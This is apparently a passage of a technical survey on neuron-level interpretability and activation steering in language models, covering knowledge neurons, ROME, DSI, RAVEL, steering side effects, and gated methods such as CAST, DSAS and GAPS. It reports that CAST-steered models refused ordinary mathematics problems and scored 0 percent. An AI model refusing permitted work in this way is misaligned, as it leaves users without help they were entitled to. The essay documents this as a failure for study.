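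Antverg and Belinkov also found that 50 neurons that could change a word's gender were not needed for the model to get it right. Shifting these neurons, selected for Spanish gender at layer 2, made 49 percent of all predictions wrong, including 37 percent that were wrong in the intended way. Setting them to zero made only 1 percent wrong, and none showed the intended change. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 without affecting the output. However, zeroing is a mild test for a neuron whose activation is usually near zero, whereas a shift of up to eight times the normal difference is far outside the usual range.

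### Two neurons for grammatical number

Dai and colleagues claimed that a handful of feed-forward neurons store a given fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same selection method to grammar, where the right answer is easier to identify. For example, BERT should assign "those" a higher probability than "that" before "horses", regardless of the rest of the sentence.

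A search using 1,000 pairs of sentences traced the choice between singular and plural to two neurons. It selected one, the plural neuron, for every combination of "these" or "those" with a plural noun, and the other for 93 percent of the combinations with "this" and 75 percent with "that". Neither neuron was selected for the opposite number. Silencing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "several" and "both", which the search had not used.

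Silencing the neurons changed few of the model's choices, even though by these measures they look like an excellent example of localisation. BERT preferred the grammatical form in 100 percent of cases before the neurons were silenced and in 94.8 percent afterwards. On three similar sets of sentences, the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. The method does little better with facts. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing the knowledge neurons produced the desired new answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

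Counting changed choices is a strict test, since the model can lose most of its preference for the right form without switching to the wrong one. Arora and colleagues measured that preference in Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the activations of about 200 neurons with their averages, the preference nearly vanished. The two studies cover different models and different kinds of agreement, but together they suggest that grammatical number might depend on a few hundred neurons rather than two.

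Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. The word is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that such neurons store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. A neuron selected for toxicity could similarly respond to vocabulary common in toxic comments. Silencing it would then affect harmless sentences that use the same words, and might not prevent a politely worded insult.

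### Changing a fact where it doesn't seem to be stored

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether changing a model's answer by editing one place in it shows that the answer was stored there. They edited whole feed-forward layers in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that the model stated correctly before the edits.

The experimenters located each fact with causal tracing. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". When they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then repeat the noisy run but restore one token's original feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers. If this raises the probability to 0.462, it has reversed half of the drop, so the tracing effect is 0.5. A large effect suggests that the restored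 outputs carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues changed the facts using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer to make the model give a new answer, such as a different city. They applied it at nine layers and compared its success with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

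One objection to these figures is that ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so the facts differed too little in how easy they were to edit for tracing to predict anything. Hase and colleagues partly answered this by testing four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success on average. That left much for the tracing effect to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

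Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit to a layer that doesn't store the fact can still override it. The same may be true of steering. If forcing 50 neurons makes a model write about football, the model responds to those neurons, but it may normally use other neurons to write about football. The evidence for this is indirect, because they edited weights, worked with layers instead of neurons, and used only short factual prompts.

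Niu and colleagues accept the tracing results but reject the suggestion that understanding a model better may not help people change it. They think both the explanations and the edits focused too narrowly on feed-forward layers and neglected attention. They also show that ROME's edits can be shallow. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

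If ROME mostly changes which words follow a particular phrase, we can learn little about the underlying fact from its success rate, and it is less surprising that the fact's location doesn't predict that rate. Hase and colleagues got the same result with paraphrased prompts, but their paraphrases kept the subject's exact name.

### Compensation after removal

A removal test can also fail because the rest of the model makes up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They removed the contribution of one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from the same layer on other prompts. They calculated how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the most likely next token before and after the removal.

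When they removed an attention layer that favoured this token, a later attention layer often contributed more to its score than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these responses made up for about 70 percent of the loss. For example, if a layer normally adds 2.0 to the score, later layers would restore about 1.4 after its removal, and the final score would fall by only 0.6. An experimenter who looked only at the final score would greatly underestimate the layer's importance.

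Some networks still work when parts are missing because they were trained with dropout, which switches parts off at random. This model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues guess that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor a network that still works despite the damage, but they haven't tested this.

Zeroing expert neurons failed to suppress concepts in the earlier work that Suau and colleagues describe. Other neurons may have compensated for the loss, or they may already have held the same information, as with neurons 1 and 2 in the made-up model. An experimenter could tell these apart by measuring the other neurons' contributions before and after the removal. They would grow under compensation and stay the same if the information was already duplicated. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, so whether silencing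 a few dozen neurons is enough to trigger compensation remains an open question.

The experiments on probing, grammar, fact editing and compensation all used models from 2023 or earlier. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in newer models without removing anything from them. They calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. The similarity is negative when one vector partly cancels the other. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. If the two vectors are of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first added.

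This is far from what chance would produce, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a similarity beyond ±0.05. The effect was absent early in training and grew as training continued. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They also found that the correction cancels some directions completely and reinforces a few others.

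They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. Their measurements establish the cancellation but not this interpretation. If they're right, it creates a problem for detection, because a neuron could respond reliably to a concept that the next layer then removes. It could also explain why steering often needs very large changes, since the next layer would cancel part of a small one. They analysed whole layers and directions, so their results don't show how often this happens to the neurons that steering methods select.

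### How Distributed Sparse Interventions choose neurons

The strongest recent evidence for sufficiency comes from *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DSI, searches for a few neurons that can make a model perform a task. A neuron here is one coordinate of an attention head's output, and the search covers all layers. Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 such neurons, Gemma 3 4B has 69,632 and Qwen 3 8B has 147,456.

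One of the 12 tasks is naming a country's capital. Each positive prompt contains ten worked examples, such as Ecuador and Quito, followed by a new country. Each negative prompt contains only the new country, with nothing to indicate the task. DSI looks for a change to the activations that makes the model answer the negative prompts correctly.

As in an ordinary steering vector, it starts with each neuron's average activation on the positive prompts minus its average on the negative ones. It then estimates how much each difference would help:

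estimated effect = activation difference × gradient

The gradient here measures how fast the score of the correct answer rises with the neuron's activation on the negative prompts. Ernst and colleagues simplify the calculation much as RelP does. Suppose three neurons have activation differences of 0.5, −0.4 and 2.0 between the prompts, and gradients of 2, −3 and 0.1. Their estimated effects are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2. With a limit of two neurons, DSI starts with the first two, even though the third has the largest activation difference.

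These estimates treat every neuron as if it acted alone. This can fail, as Ernst and colleagues show with a model that computes x² by making two copies of x and multiplying them. With x = 1, adding 1 to x before the copying raises the output from 1 to 4, and adding 1 to only one of the copies raises it from 1 to 2. The separate gains add up to 4, but making both changes gives 3 × 2 = 6, a gain of 5. In Llama, some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects for translating into French lowered the score of the correct answer.

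DSI therefore gives each neuron its own scale factor and adds that factor times the activation difference. It adjusts the factors in up to 50 steps to make the correct answers more probable, recalculating the gradient as it goes. At each step it allows only a fixed number of non-zero factors, such as 64, so neurons can enter and leave the set. It also repeats the search from ten starting points, because the best set near one starting point may not be the best overall.

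### What 64 neurons can do

Ernst and colleagues compared DSI with function vectors, a dense method that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector combines the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for following worked examples, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream at one layer. The next table shows average accuracy on new prompts without worked examples. In six tasks the model has to choose a word from the prompt, such as the only fruit in a list of animals, and in the other six it has to supply the answer itself. Function vectors don't fit Gemma 3's architecture directly.

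| Method | Llama, supply | Llama, choose | Qwen, supply | Qwen, choose | Gemma, supply | Gemma, choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 12% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% | 63% | 33% | 43% | – | – |
| 64 neurons, without the step-by-step search | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% | 72% | 74% |
| 64 neurons, DSI | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% | 86% | 96% |

Sixty-four neurons are less than 0.1 percent of the candidates in each model, and DSI's accuracy was at least 70 percent on every task. For most tasks, changing 4 to 32 neurons was enough to get the model to perform the task. This is strong evidence that changing very few neurons can be sufficient.

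This result is weaker evidence that sparse steering beats dense steering. DSI trains a separate strength for every neuron on prompts with known answers, while a function vector is mostly an average of activations. A dense vector trained on the same answers might do as well. When Ernst and colleagues let DSI change 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, depending on the model, instead of only 64, accuracy rose slightly, to between 89 and 99 percent.

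The 64 neurons also cannot hold the answers. DSI adds the same amounts to them whether the country is Ecuador or France, so the difference between answering "Quito" and "Paris" must come from the rest of the model. The intervention seems to specify the task, which the ten worked examples would otherwise do.

More than one set of neurons works. DSI finds sets spread over many heads and layers, but when Ernst and colleagues restricted the search to a single layer, a third of the way through the model, sets of 64 or more neurons were also effective. Spreading the neurons over several layers gave a clear advantage only with smaller sets. If different sets of 64 neurons can all trigger the same task, it would be arbitrary to single out one set as the neurons that encode it. Hase and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since ROME could change the same fact at almost any layer.

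DSI selects neurons only for producing the behaviour, and the experiments switch tasks on instead of off, so they don't show whether the model needs those neurons. To test this, researchers could give the model ten worked examples, hold the 64 neurons at the values they usually take on prompts without examples, and check whether the model can still do the task. They could also exclude the 64 neurons from the search and measure how well the next best set performs.

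### Neurons that recur across concepts

Ernst and colleagues also applied DSI to AxBench, where the model has to work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. DSI performed about as well as recent dense methods when it used about as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. They looked more closely at 150 concepts that DSI had steered successfully in Gemma-2 9B, with 256 neurons for each.

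Eighty-one neurons were in more than 80 percent of the 150 sets. On average, they made up at least a quarter of each set, although the concepts ranged from churches and elections to particle physics and the word "either". Chance could not produce this overlap, because the model has about 172,000 attention-head neurons. The claim of exclusivity is false for these 81 neurons.

Ernst and colleagues suggest that the recurring neurons support general processes for expressing any concept in text. Another possible explanation is the training data. DSI chose the neurons to make Gemma assign a high probability to example answers written by another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Neurons that make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini would help with this for every concept. Repeating the search with examples written by Gemma or by people would show whether the same 81 neurons are selected again.

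The remaining neurons do depend on the concept. Ernst and colleagues grouped the concepts by how much their sets of neurons overlapped, which gave 26 groups covering 135 of the 150 concepts. Most groups have a recognisable theme. One contains expressions of vulnerability, judgment and stigma, personal loss, and distressing situations, and another contains references to research reports, academic journals and datasets. Some are much less coherent, including one that combines real estate, sentence-ending punctuation and hadron physics. DSI had no information about which concepts were related, so its choice of neurons must partly reflect the concepts' meaning.

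That is evidence that DSI finds more than neurons that affect output in general, but it doesn't show that concepts are localised. If concepts are directions across many neurons, related concepts should have similar directions, so the most effective neurons for one would often be effective for the other. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* reported a similar overlap for "chair" and "table" with neurons chosen by detection alone.

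Feng and colleagues found that the coordinates AUSteer chose for one task were almost never chosen for another, unlike the neurons that recurred across concepts in DSI. The selection rules may account for the difference. AUSteer ranks coordinates by how consistently they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which favours coordinates that respond to something particular about the task. DSI ranks neurons by their effect on the output, and a neuron with a strong effect could be useful for almost any concept. The two studies also used different tasks, models and parts of the model, so both rules would have to be run on the same neurons and concepts to show whether the rule is responsible.

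## Does changing fewer neurons reduce side effects?

Weakening any steering method reduces both its intended effect and its side effects, so a sparse intervention can look harmless simply because it is weak. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized (2026)* raises this problem for SAE latents. It argues that a sparse method's win over a dense one is not convincing evidence if the comparison uses a default strength without matching the two methods.

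Suppose a dense method at its default strength lowers toxicity by 10 points and exam accuracy by 4, while a sparse method lowers them by 5 and 1.5. One way to compare them is to divide the drop in accuracy by the drop in toxicity. This gives 0.4 for the dense method and 0.3 for the sparse one, which seems to favour the sparse method. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects (2026)* uses a measure of this kind, "collateral per effect", which relates the number of later SAE latents that an intervention disturbs to the size of its effect on the token scores.

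But damage often grows faster than the effect. If the dense method's effect is proportional to its strength and its damage to the square of its strength, then at half strength it lowers toxicity by 5 points and accuracy by 1, while the sparse method lowers toxicity by the same 5 points and accuracy by 1.5. At the strength where the dense method also lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, it lowers toxicity by 6.1. A fair comparison therefore requires testing each method at many strengths and comparing the results at equal effect or equal damage.

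A test of whether changing fewer neurons reduces side effects also has to measure the behaviours the experimenter wanted to leave alone. LinEAS provides the best evidence for sparsity so far. It found that steering 1 percent of neurons left toxicity about the same as steering all of them, but it checked for side effects only with perplexity and MMLU.

### Changing the continent but not the language

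*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) scores the intended change and the side effects separately. The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates. Each entity has several attributes, which for a city are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

The test moves part of the model's activations from one prompt to another. For example, the experimenter runs Llama 2 7B on "Tokyo is a large city", takes the part of the activation vector that supposedly encodes the continent, and substitutes it while the model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". The same substitution in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". This gives two scores and their average:

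Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to the other entity's value

Iso = share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays the same

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which residual-stream neurons to substitute. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a small number of directions and substitutes the vector's components along them, which generally changes every neuron. Both train only for Cause. Huang and colleagues added versions, MDBM and MDAS, that also train for Iso. The next table shows the Disentangle scores on entities and on prompt wordings that were not in the training data.

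| Method | What it substitutes | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | All 4,096 neurons | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| DBM | Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| MDBM | Selected neurons | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | Learned directions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | Learned directions | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50 percent, because it would change none of the target answers (Cause near 0) and leave all the others unchanged (Iso near 1). Selecting neurons scored only slightly above that baseline, and learned directions scored clearly higher. MDAS scored high with features that used roughly 160 directions, or about 4 percent of the vector's dimensions. Like steering with an SAE latent, this changes few learned units but many neurons.

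Huang and colleagues also varied the size of each method's feature from about 1 to 50 percent of the available dimensions. Larger features generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. So substituting fewer neurons protected the other attributes but made the intended change less often, much as lowering the strength does.

Training for Iso raised the scores by 1.5 and 4.1 points for methods that steer neurons, and by 3.6 and 8.3 points for methods that steer directions. LinEAS's training loss has no Iso term.

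Some side effects may be unavoidable. The methods trained on labelled attributes all had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, changing the city's language as well is arguably part of the intended change. RAVEL tests single facts in one model from 2023, so its results may not carry over to steering longer text.

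### Side effects that perplexity and MMLU miss

Steering could make a model long-winded, or stop it admitting uncertainty, without making it worse at predicting Wikipedia sentences or answering multiple-choice questions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 67 behaviours, from giving examples to refusing harmful requests. They used Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

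For each of 67 behaviours, the researchers built an ordinary dense steering vector from the difference in means. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. The researchers applied each effective vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, generating four answers per prompt at each strength. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of a line through the scores across the five strengths shows how strongly steering one behaviour changes another.

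To keep the text fluent, they limited the steering strength so that perplexity, measured with the unsteered model, rose by at most 20 percent. Even so, steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 others in Gemma-3 4B, 32 in Gemma-3 12B and 33 in Qwen2.5 7B. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest change in Gemma-3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policies made the model take more initiative. These figures cover the full range from the strongest steering against a behaviour to the strongest steering towards it, so steering in one direction from zero would cause about half as much change.

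One pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in these effects. Steering that makes a model take more initiative also tends to make it give more examples and step-by-step help, and fewer short answers. Answer length alone doesn't explain this pattern, which remained when Ong and colleagues corrected the scores for it.

In a control experiment, steering along random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. A random direction shifts nearly every neuron, so shifting many neurons is evidently not enough to cause these side effects. The direction of the shift matters much more. This weakens the argument that sparse steering helps by leaving uninformative neurons alone, although the control was small and used a single random seed.

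### Predicting the side effects

Side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs.

Researchers sometimes use the similarity between two steering vectors to judge whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot correctly predict cases where steering behaviour A affects B differently from how steering B affects A. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23 percent.

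Ong and colleagues tried to forecast the effects from unsteered text alone. They trained a linear map W to predict activations a few layers after the steering site from activations at the site. They also trained a linear probe r for each behaviour, which estimates its score from the later activations. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

(W v_i) · r_j

where v_i is the steering vector for behaviour i. The formula can give different answers for the two directions because the behaviour that the experimenter steers enters as a steering vector and the other as a probe.

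The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.27 and 0.39. Measurement noise limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.8 to 0.9. For the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predicted direction of change was correct in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well, getting the direction right for 66 to 75 percent of its own largest predictions, but it can't make predictions for behaviours without a working steering vector. A behaviour's past sensitivity to other steering vectors was more useful for predicting the size of an effect. Experimenters can therefore use such forecasts to decide what to check first, but they still have to measure the effects.

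The scores also depend on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers similarly, but a human rater, one of the researchers, met the study's criterion for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours. All the interventions were dense, so the study doesn't show whether sparse ones would have fewer side effects.

### Steering only when the text calls for it

An intervention can also do less damage by acting less often. Most text that a model writes isn't toxic, and steering it away from toxicity achieves nothing. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a switch to an ordinary dense intervention. Their method, CAST, replaces the activation vector h by

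h + f(s) × αv

where s measures how closely h lines up with a "condition vector", and f(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. (At some layers, f(s) is 1 when s is below the threshold.) The condition vector comes from contrasting two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. Once the switch is on, CAST adds the steering vector at every later step.

Lee and colleagues set up the switch using 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and paired it with a steering vector that makes the model refuse. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, the refusal rate rose from 45.8 to 90.7 percent on new harmful prompts, but only from 0 to 2.2 percent on harmless prompts. Without the switch, the same kind of vector made models refuse harmless prompts too.

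CAST showed almost no side effects on general instructions, but the harmless prompts used to test its switch came from the same dataset as those used to set it up. *AlphaSteer (2025)*, which presents a competing method, tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, and the steered models scored 0 percent on both. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to answer them.

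Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a dial. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic classifier at each layer to distinguish text with the unwanted behaviour from text that should stay as it is. At every token, the classifier's output g, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the intervention to apply:

(1 − g) × h + g × T(h)

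Here T(h) is the result of applying any other steering method to h. If that method adds αv, DSAS adds gαv, so a token with g = 0.1 receives a tenth of the usual shift. The classifier needs only 32 sentences of each kind.

The next table shows the lowest toxicity each method reached on prompts designed to provoke it, while raising perplexity by at most 5 percent and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3 percent. These two limits are the capability budget.

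| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.50% | 18.53% | 29.39% |
| CAST | 11.46% | 14.07% | 11.13% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.67% | 4.51% | 14.19% |
| Contrastive activation addition with DSAS | 8.64% | 3.48% | 9.79% |
| LinEAS | 9.78% | 6.50% | 15.57% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98% | 2.26% | 12.80% |

DSAS improved both methods in all three models without removing any neurons from the intervention. Within the same budget, better timing alone cut the remaining toxicity by 18 to 65 percent. But a poor gate can make steering less effective than having no gate. In Gemma 2 2B, CAST left three times as much toxicity as contrastive activation addition without a gate.

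### A fixed gate and a moving gate

Fereidouni and colleagues designed GAPS to combine this kind of timing with a choice of neurons. CAST or DSAS sets the steering strength at the current token, and two further gates select which residual-stream neurons to change.

The fixed gate keeps a neuron if its AUROC is far enough from 0.5:

|AUROC − 0.5| > 7σ₀

where σ₀ is the standard deviation that the AUROC of an uninformative neuron would have by chance. With n₁ examples that contain the concept and n₂ that don't,

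σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

The moving gate checks each neuron again at every token. Like APP, which damps neurons and SAE latents by probability, it estimates how likely it is that the neuron's current value h came from the unwanted concept. Here p_source and p_target are normal distributions fitted to the neuron's activations on the two sets of examples, and the gate steers the neuron only if

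p_source(h) / (p_source(h) + p_target(h)) > ½

so that the current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of its absence. For neuron d, the full update is

h_d ← h_d + α × g × fixed_d × moving_d × v_d

where g is the strength from CAST or DSAS, and each gate is 1 if open and 0 if closed.

Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on toxic text and 0.5 on non-toxic text, with the same spread on both. The moving gate then opens above the midpoint, 1.25. With α = 2 and g = 0.5, a value of 1.8 falls by 1.5 to 0.3. A value of 0.9 is already on the non-toxic side and stays unchanged, whereas DSAS alone would move it to −0.6.

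The rule can fail when the spreads differ. If a neuron's standard deviation is 1 on toxic text and 0.5 on non-toxic text, a value of −1.5 is further from the toxic average than from the non-toxic one, but more probable under the wider toxic distribution. The gate would open and lower the neuron's value further.

Even so, the moving gate did better than a gate based on Haider and colleagues' activation ranges in every setting Fereidouni and colleagues tested.

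### More data opens the fixed gate wider

The fixed gate is meant to find the neurons that carry information about the concept, but how many it keeps depends on the amount of data. Chance variation shrinks as the number of examples grows, and the threshold shrinks with it:

| Examples on each side | 7σ₀ | AUROC needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.509 | No neuron can pass |
| 700 | 0.108 | Below 0.39 or above 0.61 |
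| 5,000 | 0.040 | Below 0.46 or above 0.54 |
| 7,000 | 0.034 | Below 0.47 or above 0.53 |

The gate tests whether a neuron certainly carries some information, however little. With 32 examples, which are enough for DSAS, it would exclude every neuron, even a perfect detector. With unlimited data, it would keep almost all of them, because hardly any neuron has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Fereidouni and colleagues used 700 examples on each side to remove concepts such as football, and 5,000 for toxicity. In the toxicity experiments, a neuron with an AUROC of just over 0.54 would pass. If its activations are normally distributed, its averages on toxic and non-toxic text differ by only about 0.14 standard deviations. Fereidouni and colleagues don't report how many neurons passed, so the toxicity intervention may not have been very sparse.

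The moving gate also makes the intervention sparser. An uninformative neuron will be on the toxic side about half of the time by chance, so even without the fixed gate, the moving gate should leave it unchanged at about half of the tokens. The moving gate mainly controls when neurons are changed, but its effect also includes the effect of changing fewer neurons at once.

### What each gate adds

Fereidouni and colleagues tested the two gates separately and together, on top of CAST and DSAS. They varied α and reported the lowest (best) score within the same capability budget as in the DSAS experiments, except that they measured MMLU by the probability of the correct option. The toxicity score is the percentage of continuations that are toxic, which was 6.52% for unsteered Gemma-3 4B and 6.42% for unsteered Qwen-3 1.7B. The concept score is how often the steered model mentions an unwanted concept,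 as a percentage of how often the unsteered model does, averaged over seven concepts.

| Task, model and method | No further gate | Fixed gate | Moving gate | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma, CAST | 3.70 | 2.78 | 3.06 | 2.14 |
| Toxicity, Gemma, DSAS | 3.52 | 2.06 | 1.26 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity, Qwen, CAST | 3.56 | 3.20 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Toxicity, Qwen, DSAS | 4.06 | 3.18 | 1.86 | 2.32 |
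| Concepts, Gemma, CAST | 64.66 | 69.88 | 46.36 | 49.45 |
| Concepts, Gemma, DSAS | 67.96 | 71.28 | 56.20 | 53.05 |
| Concepts, Qwen, CAST | 66.78 | 62.36 | 61.83 | 61.35 |
| Concepts, Qwen, DSAS | 66.38 | 63.94 | 60.36 | 59.24 |

The moving gate improved on CAST or DSAS alone in all eight settings, lowering the score by an average of 30 percent. The fixed gate helped in six settings and lowered the score by an average of 12 percent. In Gemma, the fixed gate made concept removal worse with both methods. With DSAS, for example, the score rose from 67.96 to 71.28. The stricter threshold used with 700 examples may have excluded useful neurons in Gemma, but the same threshold helped slightly in Qwen.

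The best result is for toxicity in Gemma with DSAS, where using both gates lowered the score from 3.52 to 0.48. Without the fixed gate, the score fell only to 1.26. Each score comes from 5,000 continuations, so these results correspond to 24 and 63 toxic outputs, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is also the setting in which Fereidouni and colleagues chose the threshold of 7, and they appear to have used the same test prompts. The exact choice mattered little, since every threshold they tried, from 5 to 9, gave a score of 0.70 or less. The best score was 0.40, with a threshold of 8 rather than the 7 they chose. Adding the fixed gate to the moving gate lowered the score by 62 percent in this setting, but by an average of only 1 percent in the other seven.

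Part of that 62 percent may arise because the version with both gates was steered closer to the limit. Its perplexity was 3 percent above the unsteered model's, and its MMLU score was 2.9 percent below. With only the moving gate, perplexity was 5 percent below the unsteered model's and the MMLU score was 2.4 percent below. With finer steps in α, the moving gate alone might have removed somewhat more toxicity before reaching the limit. The drop in perplexity is also odd for a steered model, and shows that perplexity does not measure damage alone.

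In the experiments, leaving out neurons that carry no reliable information about the concept usually reduces the damage a little when there is no moving gate, but it can also remove neurons that were helping. Adding this fixed gate to a moving gate has almost no benefit outside one favourable setting. Deciding when to steer, first for the token and then for each neuron, has a larger and more consistent benefit. Comparing the moving gate with random gates that change the same number of neurons at each token would show how much of its benefit comes from timing and how much from sparsity.

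### How far the GAPS results reach

Both models are small, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The main results come from steering at layer 15. Fereidouni and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiments, but not concept removal, at layer 18 and again found lower perplexity at the same level of toxicity.

Where the gates help also depends on which of the two capability measures is used. Over the full range of strengths, GAPS preserved Gemma's MMLU score better than CAST or DSAS alone when removing toxicity, but made almost no difference to it when removing concepts. The pattern was reversed in Qwen. A method that spared everything unrelated to the target should do well on both measures.

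Neither measure would detect most of the changes that Ong and colleagues found, or a failure like CAST's on mathematics problems. Ong and colleagues also used Gemma-3 4B as one of the models in which they measured 67 behaviours, and dense steering changed about 22 behaviours in it each time, besides the one being steered. Measuring the same behaviours under GAPS, with and without the fixed gate, would show how many of those changes it avoids.
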